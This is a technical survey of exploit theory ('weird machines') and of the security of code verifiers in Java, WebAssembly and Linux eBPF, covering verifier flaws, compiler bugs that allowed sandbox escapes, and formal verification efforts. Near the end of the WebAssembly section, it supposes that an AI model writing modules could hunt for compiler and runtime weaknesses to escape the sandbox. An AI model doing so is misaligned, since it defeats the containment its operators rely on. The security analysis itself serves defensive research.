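In the 2018 blog post *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien argues that exploitation depends much more on which states an attacker can reach than on what the attacker can compute. An attacker who exchanges messages with a target can do the computing on their own machine. If that computation counted, even IMAP, a protocol for reading email, would be Turing-complete. In practice, attackers want integer arithmetic and the ability to read and write any part of memory. Dullien accepts that a Turing-complete computation with access to all of memory can reach any bad state, but the danger then comes from its access to memory rather than its computational power.

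The blog post also objects to the use of "weird machine" for any surprising computer built from features that work as designed. Under the formal definition, the *Magic* cards and the 8086 processor in CSS are not weird machines, because neither enters a weird state. The same applies to other cases of DATA, and the definition fits a QUIRK best.

### Proofs that leave room for extra computation

Vanegue had earlier looked for weird machines in proof-carrying code (*The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, 2014). In this scheme, which George Necula introduced in 1997, an untrusted program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient doesn't need to trust the sender, because checking the proof is easy even if the proof was hard to find.

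Such a proof shows that certain conditions hold at certain points in the program, for example that an address is valid just before the program uses it. It doesn't rule out other computations between those points, so two different programs can satisfy the same proof, and one may contain computations that the specification doesn't mention. Vanegue calls this problem "program proof aliasing".

Extra computation can also come from unexpected paths through the same code. An exception can interrupt a block of instructions halfway, or an attacker can make the processor enter the block in the middle. Vanegue adds these paths to the program's normal map of possible jumps and calls the result a weird control-flow graph. An attack is a sequence of states along this graph that gets steadily closer to the state the attacker wants, such as a successful login without a password.

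Requiring every proof to fit exactly one program would avoid aliasing, but then even two programs that always behave identically would need different proofs, and a compiler couldn't optimize a program without invalidating its proof. Vanegue suggests a logic that tracks how often a program uses each register and memory cell, but doesn't construct one.

The seriousness of this problem is debatable. A safety policy is meant to admit many programs, and Vanegue acknowledges that proof-carrying code never guaranteed that a program would do only what its specification describes. If the policy covers everything the recipient cares about, the extra computation is harmless. The danger comes from what the policy or its model of the machine leaves out. In foundational proof-carrying code, a stricter variant, the rules for each instruction also state which parts of memory it leaves unchanged, so less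 can go unnoticed. Even there, an error in the model of memory can invalidate the guarantee. The paper contains no worked attack, and it recommends combining such proofs with cryptographic signatures, which detect any change to the program.

### Exploits as failures of compilation

Programmers rarely write down the intended machine, which makes Dullien's definitions hard to apply to an existing program. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) defines exploits in terms of the programming language instead. A compiler translates a program from a high-level source language into a lower-level target language. An exploit is an attack on the translated program that has an effect no program in the source language could have produced.

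More formally, let V be a vulnerable piece of source code and V↓ its translation. Write C[V] for V combined with surrounding source code C, and A[V↓] for the translation combined with an attacker's low-level code or input A. A is an exploit if the behavior of A[V↓] does not correspond to that of C[V] for any C. The weird machine of V is the set of all behaviors that exploits of V can produce.

Database queries provide a simple example. In the source language, a query takes a number and returns the record of the user with that number. The translation builds the query as text and inserts whatever the user typed. An attacker can add to the query's condition so that it holds for every user, and the database then returns the whole table, which no number could make it do in the source language.

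The definition also shows whether a repair is complete. Paykin and colleagues take a source language that has only numbers from 0 upward and a target language that also has negative ones. The source program prints the number x:

| Program | Unintended behavior that an attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| Print x | It prints a negative number |
| Print x if it is at least 0, otherwise do nothing | It prints nothing, although the original always prints a number |
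| Print x if it is at least 0, otherwise print 0 | None |

Some consequences of the definition are less intuitive. Suppose a login function in C contains a fixed password, and a guess of a certain length makes its error message reveal that password. According to Paykin and colleagues, this is not an exploit, because another C program could print the same text without any bug. It would be an exploit if the function loaded the password from a protected file. Making a program run out of memory also counts as an exploit if the source language assumes unlimited memory.

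The two theories also differ on some attacks. Dullien's definition of exploitation requires a weird state. If a flipped bit turns an ordinary user's account into an administrator's, the states before and after are both sane, so this isn't exploitation by Dullien's definition. It is by Paykin and colleagues' definition, because the source program has no way to make the change. The proof for the flat array also covers such jumps between sane states, which is more than Dullien's definition requires. Conversely, a program can enter a weird state and still behave just as some correct program would, which Paykin and colleagues consider harmless.

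Their main theorem is that a compiler allows no exploits exactly when it meets an existing standard, which is to preserve every property that a piece of source code has in all possible surroundings. They expect ordinary compilers not to meet this standard.

They also agree that attackers want an easy and efficient way to program their attacks, rather than Turing completeness. For a better measure, they turn to Bratus and Shubina, who argued in a 2017 position paper that exploits need formal models. The proposed measure is whether an attacker can assemble large attacks from small parts that are easy to understand. If so, the attacker can write new attacks like ordinary programs instead of crafting each one by hand.

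### From toy servers to real software

Nobody appears to have extended a proof like the one for the flat array to software of realistic size. Paykin and colleagues' longest example is a chain of four toy languages. The most recent formal work in Dartmouth's list is a 2022 paper by Vanegue on a logic for reasoning about adversaries.

In 2018 *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, by the security company Trail of Bits, proposed searching for weird machines automatically. It describes functions that accept more than their programmers intended. For example, a compiled function that adds an item to a linked list will work on almost any memory address, so an attacker can use it to read or change memory. Trail of Bits planned to find such functions in browsers and operating systems, and perhaps to prove that some bugs are unexploitable, but conceded that the necessary tools didn't exist yet. It also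 wanted to look for Turing-complete pieces of code, although Dullien had rejected Turing completeness as a criterion.

Real programs are difficult to analyze in this way because a single bug can often lead to many weird states, and a proof has to follow all of them. Links between memory cells make this harder, since one damaged link can affect data anywhere. Experts have repeatedly wrongly judged bugs to be harmless. Dullien's examples are flaws in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, and the bit flips caused by Rowhammer.

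For existing software, Dullien recommends defenses that detect damaged memory and stop the program quickly, whatever the attacker planned to do next. Blocking only one technique is like banning one phrase in a programming language. Once the attacker finds another way to express the same thing, they can reuse it in later attacks on the same program.

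## Checking untrusted bytecode in Java and WebAssembly

The defenses that Dullien recommends stop a program after something has damaged its memory. Java and WebAssembly are designed to prevent that damage by checking untrusted code before it runs. Both are full programming languages, so no checker can predict everything a program will compute. Both systems restrict what a program is allowed to do, but unlike the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, they don't try to limit how long it runs.

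### Running a program with types instead of values

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, and web pages soon carried small Java programs called applets, which ran on the visitor's computer. They arrived as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary computer that the Java software simulates. Like TrueType's instructions, Java's mostly work on a stack. Some values are numbers, and others are references to objects in memory. If an applet could use a number as a reference, it could read or change memory at an address of its choice. The bytecode verifier has to rule this out before the program starts.

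To do so, it goes through each method (Java's term for a function) with types in place of values. Leroy, in *Java bytecode verification*, treats the various algorithms for this as forms of dataflow analysis, which carries facts about data along every path through a program. Suppose a method receives a number n and an array, and has to return an array:

| | Instruction | Types on the stack afterwards |
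|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push the array | Array |
| 2 | Push n | Array, integer |
| 3 | Remove n, and jump to 5 if it was 0 | Array |
| 4 | Replace the array with its length | Integer |
| 5 | Return the top of the stack as an array | The verifier rejects the method |

If n is 0, instruction 5 receives an array. Otherwise it receives an integer, and the caller would use the array's length as an address. An attacker could pick that address by creating an array of the right length. The verifier rejects the method even if every caller passes 0, because it works without the actual values.

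When two paths meet with different kinds of object on the stack, the verifier also continues, using a more general type that covers both. In a loop, the types at the start depend on those at the end, so the verifier repeats the analysis until nothing changes. The analysis always ends because each change leads to a more general type and a program has only finitely many types.

### Bugs in the verifier

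*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) reports a significant number of flaws in Java and two browsers that supported it. It traces some to programming errors and others to differences between the Java language and its bytecode. For example, Java source code has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary place in a method, but bytecode does. An attacker can write bytecode by hand, so a rule that only the compiler enforces gives no protection.

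The three Princeton researchers also provided information for a warning from the CERT Coordination Center (1996) about a weakness in the verifier. According to a notice from IEEE, CERT advised people to disable Java in the Netscape browser until a patch was available.

Subroutines were particularly hard to verify. A Java "finally" block runs no matter how the code before it ends. Early compilers stored such a block once, as a subroutine that several places in the method could call. Suppose a variable holds an integer at one call and a reference at another, and the subroutine never touches it. If the verifier merged the two types in the usual way, the variable would be unusable after both calls. To accept code that uses the variable afterwards, the verifier has to track which types belong to which call. It also has to prevent the program from misusing the return addresses.

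Sun's specification described verification in prose, without formal rules. In 1998 Raymie Stata and Martín Abadi published typing rules for subroutines. Stephen Freund and John Mitchell combined these with rules for creating objects, and found that Sun's verifier accepted a program that used an object before initializing it. *Java Virtual Machine Security Flaw Revealed* (Clark, 1999) describes another flaw, which Karsten Sohr of the University of Marburg found in several then-current versions of Java. In some circumstances the verifier didn't check code completely, which could let a web page take control of a visitor's computer.

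In *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), Johnson, Thien and colleagues attribute Java's difficulties partly to its complex type system, which required a complex verifier.

### Sending the types along with the code

Later versions of Java replaced most of the inference with checking. Since Java 6 (2006), compilers can add a map to each method that lists the types on the stack and in the variables wherever paths meet. Java 7 (2011) made these maps compulsory for classes in its new file format, which also bans subroutines. The verifier now needs to go through a method only once, checking at each jump that the current types fit the map at the destination.

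The verifier checks the map against the code, so an attacker gains nothing by supplying a false one. In the example above, the map must list what is on the stack at instruction 5. If it lists an array, the check fails on the path from instruction 4, which brings an integer. If it lists an integer, the check fails on the jump from instruction 3. If it lists a type general enough to cover both, the check fails at the return instruction, which requires an array. In proof-carrying code, the supplier likewise provides a proof and the recipient checks it.

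### Permissions and the end of the Security Manager

A call to delete a file can be well typed, so the verifier alone doesn't limit what a program does with Java's libraries. The Security Manager enforced those limits. Before a sensitive operation, the library called it to check whether the code behind the request had permission. The verifier prevented programs from bypassing this check, for example by forging a reference to the library's private data.

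A verifier bug lets in code that breaks the type rules, but the permission system can fail even when all code obeys them. Suppose a library method has full privileges and reads files for its callers, but its programmer left out the permission check. An applet can then read any file by calling the method normally, and even a perfect verifier would accept the applet. Preventing such attacks requires correct checks in every sensitive method of a very large library.

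OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, has since abandoned the Security Manager. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) deprecated it in Java 17. By then it had not been the main protection for client-side programs for many years, server operators rarely used it, and it took a lot of work to maintain. Reinhold (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, announced OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, which prevents developers from turning on the Security Manager and took effect in JDK 24 in 2025. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a future release will also remove its programming interface.

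The verifier remains, but a verified program can now open any file that the operating system lets the Java process open. Anyone who wants to run untrusted Java code has to confine the whole process from outside.

### What WebAssembly left out

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a bytecode that the major browser makers developed together, mainly for programs written in languages such as C and C++. The W3C announced it in 2015. Cloud companies also use it to run many customers' code within one process. A Wasm program, called a module, has no built-in library for files or networks. It can affect the outside world only through functions that its host, such as the browser, provides.

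The design avoids several of the features that made Java hard to check:

| Difficulty in Java | WebAssembly's answer |
|---|---|
| A jump can lead to any instruction in the method | Code consists of nested blocks and loops, and a jump can only leave or restart one that encloses it |
| The original verifier had to infer the types where paths meet | Each block declares its types |
| References lead to many classes of objects | Version 1.0 has only four types of value, all of them numbers |
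| A forged reference could reach any memory | An address is a position in the module's own memory, and the engine checks that it is within bounds |

A WebAssembly module's own memory, called linear memory, is a single array of bytes. Any integer can serve as an address in it, so version 1.0 has no references that code could forge.

These choices allow a checker to validate a module in one pass. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, built such a checker and proved that it accepts exactly the programs that the typing rules allow. Code that can never run, such as instructions after an unconditional jump, made this more complicated. The rules treat any values that such code needs as already on the stack, but the types must still be consistent. Code that pushes one integer and then adds two integers passes, because the other integer could already be there.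 Code that pushes an integer and a floating-point number and then adds two integers fails, because one of the values has the wrong type. Watt's checker handles unreachable code with a placeholder that can stand for any type.

### Three errors in the draft specification

The working group behind Wasm wrote its specification as mathematical rules and stated that the type system was sound, but nobody had published a proof. Soundness here consists of preservation and progress. Preservation means a program keeps its type after each step. Progress means a well-typed program can take another step unless it has finished or trapped, which is Wasm's term for stopping with an error.

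Watt translated the rules into the proof-checking software Isabelle and found that the draft was not sound. A trap inside nested blocks could get stuck on its way out instead of ending the program. The typing rules accepted a return instruction outside any function. A function supplied by the host could also meet all the conditions set for it and still make a well-typed module crash.

The working group corrected these errors. *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, by Watt, Rao and colleagues, says it did so before publishing the specification. With the corrections, Watt completed the soundness proof. The proof doesn't cover how an engine decodes a module's binary file or links it to its host.

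### Memory errors inside the sandbox

The bounds check protects the host from a module, but it doesn't protect the module's data from the module's own bugs. A C program compiled to Wasm keeps its arrays, its text and part of its stack together in linear memory, where an overflow in one item can overwrite another. In *Everything Old is New Again*, Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020) found that many classic attacks that common defenses now block in native programs still work in Wasm.

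An operating system can make parts of a native program's data read-only, but *WADE* (2026) notes that everything in Wasm's linear memory stays writable. Wasm also lacks stack canaries, which are known values placed next to data on the stack that reveal an overflow if they change. *Fuzzm* (Lehmann, Torp and Pradel, 2021) adds that some flaws are even easier to exploit in Wasm than in native code.

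In Dullien's terms, the C program enters a weird state while the Wasm machine that runs it stays in a sane state. A validator can't detect this because it has no information about what the C programmer intended.

A memory error in a WebAssembly module can have consequences outside the module. *An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications* (Corrias, Pisu and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios in which such an error leads to an ordinary web attack such as SQL injection, where an attacker alters a database query. For instance, an overflow could overwrite the text of a query before the module passes it to the host. The attacker gains whatever authority the host gave the module, without escaping the sandbox.

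### An address that Cranelift computed wrongly

Engines usually compile a validated module to machine code for speed. Validation happens before compilation, so it can't catch the compiler's mistakes. The engine Wasmtime uses a compiler called Cranelift, which replaces patterns of simple operations with the processor's instructions, a step known as lowering.

VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, explain a flaw from 2023 with a severity rating of 9.9 out of 10. It affected modules that computed an address by shifting a 32-bit number x to the left by up to three places. A shift of three places multiplies x by 8, and Wasm discards any bits beyond the 32nd. Processors of the x86-64 family can shift, add and load in a single instruction, and one of Cranelift's rules made use of this. But the instruction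 works with 64 bits, so it kept the extra bits:

Correct address: start of memory + (8x mod 2³²)

Compiled address: start of memory + 8x

If x is 2³¹ + 1, then 8x is 2³⁴ + 8. The module should access the byte at position 8 of its memory, but the compiled code accessed a byte 16 gigabytes further on. In Wasmtime, a malicious module could use this to read and write memory 6 to 34 gigabytes away from its own. The module was valid WebAssembly, so it passed validation. Cranelift's developers fixed the flaw by deleting the rule.

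### Type confusion in V8

Several flaws in V8, Chrome's engine, have involved type confusion, in which the engine treats a value as the wrong type. Newer versions of Wasm include references to objects, which brought back some of Java's difficulties. A reference type can allow or forbid null, a reference to no object. If it forbids null, the engine can skip the null check.

*CVE 2025 5959* (2025) describes how V8 compared certain reference types only by their index numbers. V8 therefore treated a type that allows null as equal to one that forbids it, and code could receive a null where it expected an object. The Wasm rules distinguish the two types, so the error was in V8's implementation. This error is closer to validation than Cranelift's was, because a validator also has to compare types.

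GitHub Security Lab reported a type confusion in V8 that attackers could reach through custom descriptors, an experimental Wasm feature. V8 stores shortcuts for accessing objects with a known layout, and it kept using one after an object's layout had changed. To take over the browser process that displays the page, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the V8 heap sandbox, a barrier around the engine's own data.

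Such bugs also occur outside Wasm. OSV's *CVE-2026-85046* (2026) lists a type confusion in V8 from September 2026 without mentioning Wasm.

### Checking the compiled code

Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm in 2021 to catch compiler bugs by checking the compiled machine code. It examines the output of Lucet, a Wasm compiler that the cloud company Fastly used. An error in one of Lucet's optimizations had once allowed modules to escape the sandbox. VeriWasm checks that a module stays within its linear memory, stack and global variables, and that its jumps, calls and returns lead only to permitted places.

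The memory check resembles Java's verifier but needs far fewer types. Lucet reserves 8 gigabytes of addresses for each module. The module can use the lower half, and the upper half is a guard region with no usable memory. Each access adds at most two offsets to the start of the 8 gigabytes. If each offset is below 2³² (4 gigabytes), the resulting address can't be past the guard region.

VeriWasm therefore only needs to track whether each register holds the start of linear memory, a number below 2³², or something unknown. For example, copying the lower half of a register onto itself sets the upper half to 0, so the register then holds a number below 2³². VeriWasm follows every path and rejects any access that might use an unknown value. This kind of check would also catch an error like Cranelift's, because 8x can exceed 2³² even if x doesn't.

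Johnson and colleagues used the proof checker Coq to prove that the analysis never accepts an unsafe program. While working on the proof, they found four checks they had forgotten. VeriWasm detected all 11 bugs in a collection from Lucet and earlier sandboxes. In a test of correct programs, it accepted all 119 modules, including 103 in use at Fastly. Checking took 8.6 seconds on average and up to three minutes, which is too slow for a browser that compiles code while a user waits.

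The proof doesn't cover the disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, or the runtime that sets up a module's memory. VeriWasm also works only with Lucet. *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021) extended VeriWasm to check more conditions. If a module meets them, the host can skip some protective code when it switches into and out of the module.

### Checking the compiler's rules

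VanHattum and colleagues built Crocus, a tool that checks Cranelift's lowering rules instead of each compiled program. For each rule, an automatic solver searches for an input on which the original operations and the machine instructions give different results. It found one for the faulty rule from 2023 in under a second. Crocus verified most of the rules for Wasm 1.0's integer operations on 64-bit ARM processors, although the solver ran out of time on some multiplications and divisions. Verified rules made up only 19.8% of the rules Cranelift used to compile Wasm's official test suite.

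Its successor, Arrival, can check long chains of rules and takes the meaning of most instructions from ARM's specification. In *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report that Arrival verified 10,807 cases and timed out on 27.

Arrival also found a division bug in rules that Crocus had wrongly approved. An 8-bit signed number ranges from −128 to 127, so −128 divided by −1 has no valid result, and the program should stop. The compiled code tested for −128 by subtracting 1 and checking for an overflow, but it used 32-bit arithmetic, where −129 is a valid number, so the check never caught −128. Wasm wasn't at risk, because it has no 8-bit integers.

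Both tools leave parts of the compiler unchecked. Arrival doesn't cover the optimizations that Cranelift performs before lowering. *Control flow specs in Arrival* (Stanisic, 2026) notes that neither tool handles control flow, such as jumps and conditional branches.

A proof also applies only to the version of the rules that the researchers examined. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that Wasmtime's developers spent three weeks searching the engine with large language models and found 11 vulnerabilities. The two most serious were compiler bugs that allowed sandbox escapes. One was in Cranelift's lowering rules for ARM, and the other was in Winch, a newer alternative to Cranelift.

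According to *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the Julia programming language project, the Cranelift bug let a module pass the bounds check with one address and then load from another. It affected only modules with 64-bit memory addresses, and only if certain protections were off. Researchers had formally verified Cranelift's lowering rules, but version 32 of Wasmtime introduced the bug, and nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. Once the model was updated, the verifier reported the same bug. The developers now plan to verify every change to the rules automatically.

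### How much trust moves to the compiler

Wasm's simple design makes validation easier to get right, but the validator's guarantee only holds if the compiler preserves it. Watt's formal version of the language rules is about 700 lines. Cranelift's ARM backend has about 3,600 lines of lowering rules and 10,000 lines of ordinary code, and a single mistake there can let a program escape the sandbox. Java has the same weakness, since it also compiles verified bytecode to machine code.

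Each method of verification leaves something to trust. A host that checks compiled code with VeriWasm doesn't have to trust the compiler, but it does have to trust about 3,000 lines of verifier code, the disassembler and the runtime. A host that relies on verified lowering rules still has to trust the rest of the compiler and the descriptions of what each operation should do. An interpreter avoids compilation, and Watt proved one correct, but interpreters are slower and Watt's needs unverified code to load modules. *SafeJIT* (November 2026) presents an engine, verified down to the machine code, that compiles programs while they run, using guesses about how they will behave.

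If an AI model writes the modules, the weakest point is probably the compiler or runtime rather than the validator. Language models helped find 11 vulnerabilities in Wasmtime, of which six were in the compilers, five in the runtime and none in validation. A model that writes modules could look for similar weaknesses.

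## The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel

Unlike Java and WebAssembly, eBPF can't let a valid program run forever, because its programs run inside the Linux kernel, where an endless loop could freeze the whole machine. eBPF grew out of a small language for choosing which network packets to capture. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), it has been part of Linux since version 3.18, released in December 2014. A user loads a program into the running kernel, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into machine code. The kernel then runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet. Companies use eBPF for load balancing, monitoring and access control.

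The verifier must check that a program finishes, uses only memory it is allowed to access, and releases any locks it takes. The program calls helper functions, which are ordinary kernel routines, for anything else it needs from the kernel. It can keep data between runs in tables called maps.

### Tracking values by ranges and known bits

An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers. The verifier follows the program's possible paths and records a set of values that each register might hold, a method called abstract interpretation. Java's verifier does something similar with types, but types can't show whether an index is within an array's bounds.

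The verifier describes each set in two ways. One is a range, with a minimum and a maximum. The other is a pattern in which each bit is 0, 1 or unknown (x). For example, 01x0 stands for 0100 or 0110, which is 4 or 6. Suppose a program reads a byte from a packet and uses it to pick an entry from a 16-entry array of bytes:

| Instruction | Known bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Load a byte from the packet | xxxxxxxx | 0 to 255 |
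| AND it with 6 (binary 110) | 00000xx0 | 0 to 6 |
| Add 8 | 00001xx0 | 8 to 14 |
| Read the entry at that position | | Accepted, because the last entry is number 15 |

Without the AND, the position could be as high as 263, and the verifier would reject the program. A comparison can also narrow a range. If a register's value can be 5 to 15 and the program jumps when it is above 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on the path that jumps and 5 to 10 on the path that doesn't.

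The verifier can use a register's range and its known bits to refine each other. A register with the range 2 to 6 and the bits 01x0, where x is unknown, can't hold 2 or 3, so the verifier raises the minimum to 4. It keeps four ranges per register, since a program may use all 64 bits or only the lower 32, and may treat them as signed or unsigned. Thirty-two 1s, for instance, mean 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned number and −1 as a signed one.

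The verifier also tracks which registers hold pointers. For example, it rejects a program that puts the number 1 in a register and then uses it as an address (*eBPF verifier*, Linux kernel documentation).

Twenty branches in a row can produce over a million paths. The verifier therefore stops following a path when it reaches a point in the program that it has already found safe for a set of values that includes the current ones. The timeline in *Making Sense of State Pruning*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, dates this shortcut to September 29, 2014, three days after the first version of the verifier.

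### One wrong rule

For each operation, the verifier has a rule that computes the set of possible results from the sets of possible inputs. A rule is sound if it never leaves out a real result:

if x is in A and y is in B, then f(x, y) is in g(A, B)

Here f is the real operation, g is the verifier's rule, and A and B are the recorded sets. The guarantee depends on the "if". Once a real value lies outside its recorded set, even a perfectly sound rule can give a wrong answer. Suppose one faulty rule records a register as 0 when it really holds 1:

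| Instruction | Verifier's record | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Operation with the faulty rule | 0 | 1 |
| Multiply by 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Read that entry of a 16-entry array | Accepted as entry 0 | Reads far past the end |

The eBPF verifier's rules for multiplication and array access are both correct, but a small error in another rule makes the verifier's arithmetic differ from the processor's. Because the attacker can choose the multiplier, they can enlarge that difference enough to access other parts of the kernel's memory.

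Several documented flaws followed this pattern. One came from a change meant to improve the ranges after 32-bit comparisons (Beattie, 2020, *CVE-2020-8835*). It allowed a standard user to take full control of a computer, and Paul won $30,000 for demonstrating it at the hacking contest Pwn2Own (Paul, 2020, *CVE-2020-8835*). Kernel developers then added separate ranges for the lower 32 bits, and these contained new errors. The 32-bit rule for OR used the 64-bit ranges by mistake (simonscannell, 2021, *CVE-2020-27194*). CVE-2021-3490 was a related flaw in the 32-bit rules for bitwise operations. Paul used another wrong calculation in the new ranges to break out of a container, an isolated environment for running software (Leong, 2021, *CVE-2021-31440*).

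### Contradictions on paths that never run

A more recent problem caused the verifier to reject safe programs. Suppose a register's known bits show that it holds exactly 15, but its recorded range is still 0–15, and the program jumps if the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed this impossible jump and narrowed the range to 0–10. Combining that range with the known bits produced a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10.

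This contradiction proves that the path can never run. The verifier reset the register to "any value" and kept checking the path instead of dropping it. It could then reject the program for an unsafe access in code that would never run, or reach its limit on checked instructions. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) documents such failures over more than three years, across kernel versions 5.19 to 7.1. In one case, the networking software Cilium couldn't load valid programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

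Their repair checks whether any value fits all the descriptions at once. Take the range 5 to 11 and the bit pattern x100, which matches 4 and 12. The first match from 5 upward is 12, which is outside the range, so no value fits both descriptions and the verifier can drop the path. The check adds 1.48% to verification time on average. Vishwanathan and colleagues formally verified the function that finds the next match, and Linux has adopted it. Linux 6.18 also includes a new known-bits rule for multiplication, the subject of *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026).

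### From 4,096 instructions to millions of years

eBPF has become much more expressive since 2014:

| Year | What programs could now do |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Run up to 4,096 instructions, with no loops |
| 2019 | Use loops that the verifier can follow to their end, with a limit of 1 million checked instructions for privileged users |
| 2022 | Call a helper, bpf_loop, that repeats a function a given number of times |
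| 2023 | Loop over the items that a kernel iterator supplies |
| 2024 | Use an arena, a large area of memory shared with an ordinary process |

The verifier still checks simple loops one iteration at a time, according to *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, a 2026 LWN.net article. A ten-instruction loop that runs 200,000 times can therefore exceed the verifier's instruction limit, even though a processor would finish it in about a millisecond. Eduard Zingerman is working on a better method.

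The verifier doesn't have to follow every pass of a loop that uses the bpf_loop helper. One call can repeat a function about 8 million times (2²³), and that function can itself call bpf_loop. At one nanosecond per pass, two nested calls would take almost 20 hours and three would take nearly 19,000 years. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, tested this with a program that passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds before they stopped it. They calculated that further nesting, combined with tail calls (jumps from one eBPF program to another), could keep a program running for millions of years. The program would hold a lock the whole time, preventing the kernel from completing some routine cleanup.

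eBPF is not strictly Turing-complete within a single run, although some developers now describe it as Turing-complete. Each call to bpf_loop has a maximum number of iterations, the verifier limits how deeply calls can nest, and a program can make only 33 tail calls. A run therefore can't carry out the unbounded search in Kleene's theorem.

An eBPF program can carry out the steps of a Turing machine over many runs, one step per packet, because the kernel starts the program again at every event and maps keep their data in between. The computation continues as long as packets keep arriving. This is a case of COMPOSITION, like the CSS page that relied on a person pressing keys. The size of the maps still limits the memory, so the system is strictly a finite-state machine.

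Neither limit is much use to someone who has to keep a server running, because a program that is proven to finish can still block the kernel for 19,000 years.

### Why ordinary users lost access

Linux once let any user load certain kinds of eBPF program, but the kernel now disables this by default. *Rex* (Jia, Qin et al., 2025) gives three reasons. The first is Spectre, a family of hardware attacks. A processor may guess the outcome of a bounds check and continue before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, from which an attacker can infer secret data. The verifier's ranges describe only the steps whose results the processor keeps, so they don't cover the discarded ones, and blocking all of those would slow programs considerably.

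Researchers also kept finding flaws in the verifier. eBPF's developers chose to assume that a program's intent is known, rather than build a sandbox for unknown code like the one browsers use for WebAssembly. That assumption doesn't hold for code from an untrusted person or AI model.

The verifier still matters for security because Linux can give a user or container permission to load eBPF programs without giving it full control of the machine. In 2024, researchers found a verifier flaw that had been in the kernel for four years and let a user or container with this limited permission take full control.

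### The case for replacing the verifier

Jia and colleagues argued in 2023 that checking bytecode in the kernel can't deliver the promised safety. They searched the kernel's records for 2021 and 2022 and found 40 security-related bug fixes, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helper functions. A perfect verifier would have prevented only the bugs in the verifier, because a verifier doesn't check the helpers' code.

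Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding about 50 every two years. About a third could end up calling 500 or more other kernel functions, and one could reach over 4,800. Jia and colleagues crashed the kernel by passing this last helper a data structure containing a null pointer. The verifier didn't check the structure's contents.

One view is that eBPF's helper functions exist because of its restrictions. When developers can't express a task in eBPF, or can't get it past the verifier, they move it into kernel code that the verifier doesn't check. On this view, a stricter language for extensions can leave more unsafe code in the system as a whole.

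Their alternative became Rex. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and the kernel doesn't analyze the compiled program. Runtime checks cover what the compiler can't guarantee. One such check uses a regular timer to detect an extension that has run too long and redirect it to code that releases its locks and removes it from the kernel. A program like the nested loops would therefore stop after a set time.

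Jia and colleagues also examined 72 changes to three eBPF projects in which developers had rewritten safe code to satisfy the verifier. The most common remedy was to split a program into smaller ones. In one case, the compiler copied a pointer with a 32-bit instruction, which made the verifier treat it as a plain number, so developers had to insert low-level code by hand. The verifier's error messages are often little help. Zheng, Ji and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) and found that the error shows where checking stopped rather than where the verifier lost the information it needed.

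To test Rex, its designers rewrote BMC, an eBPF program that answers requests to a cache server from within the kernel:

| | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs needed for BMC | 7 | 2 in principle (for incoming and outgoing packets), since there is no size limit |
| Lines of code | 513 (C) | 326 (Rust) |
| Requests per second on 8 cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |
| Time to take and release a lock | 130 nanoseconds | 183 nanoseconds |

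The speeds suggest that runtime checks don't slow execution too much, at least for this program. The line counts are weaker evidence because they come from a single program that Rex's own designers rewrote in a different language.

Rex also requires trust in the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier, and in 3,500 lines of Rust that connect extensions to the kernel, including 360 lines of unsafe Rust. Extensions still call many of the existing helpers. Rust's types can rule out some bad arguments to these helpers, but they can't fix a mistake inside one. The timer can't stop an extension that runs while the processor is handling a hardware interrupt. Jia and colleagues state that Rex protects against programming errors, not malicious authors.

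*Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap) describes KFlex, which checks an extension's use of the kernel before the extension runs, but relies on runtime checks for the extension's own memory and its termination.

### Proving the range rules

Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues have tried to repair the verifier. In *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), they present Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code for each rule into a logical formula. An automatic solver then looks for inputs whose real result the rule leaves out, which would violate the soundness condition. If the solver finds any, Agni tries to generate a short eBPF program that triggers the error.

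"Verifying the Verifier: eBPF Range Analysis Verification" checks the verifier's value tracking in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and reports 27 previously unknown bugs in the older ones. Unrelated changes had already fixed all 27. For about 97% of the unsound cases, a program of at most three instructions was enough to show the error. The paper also proves that the value tracking in version 5.19 is sound.

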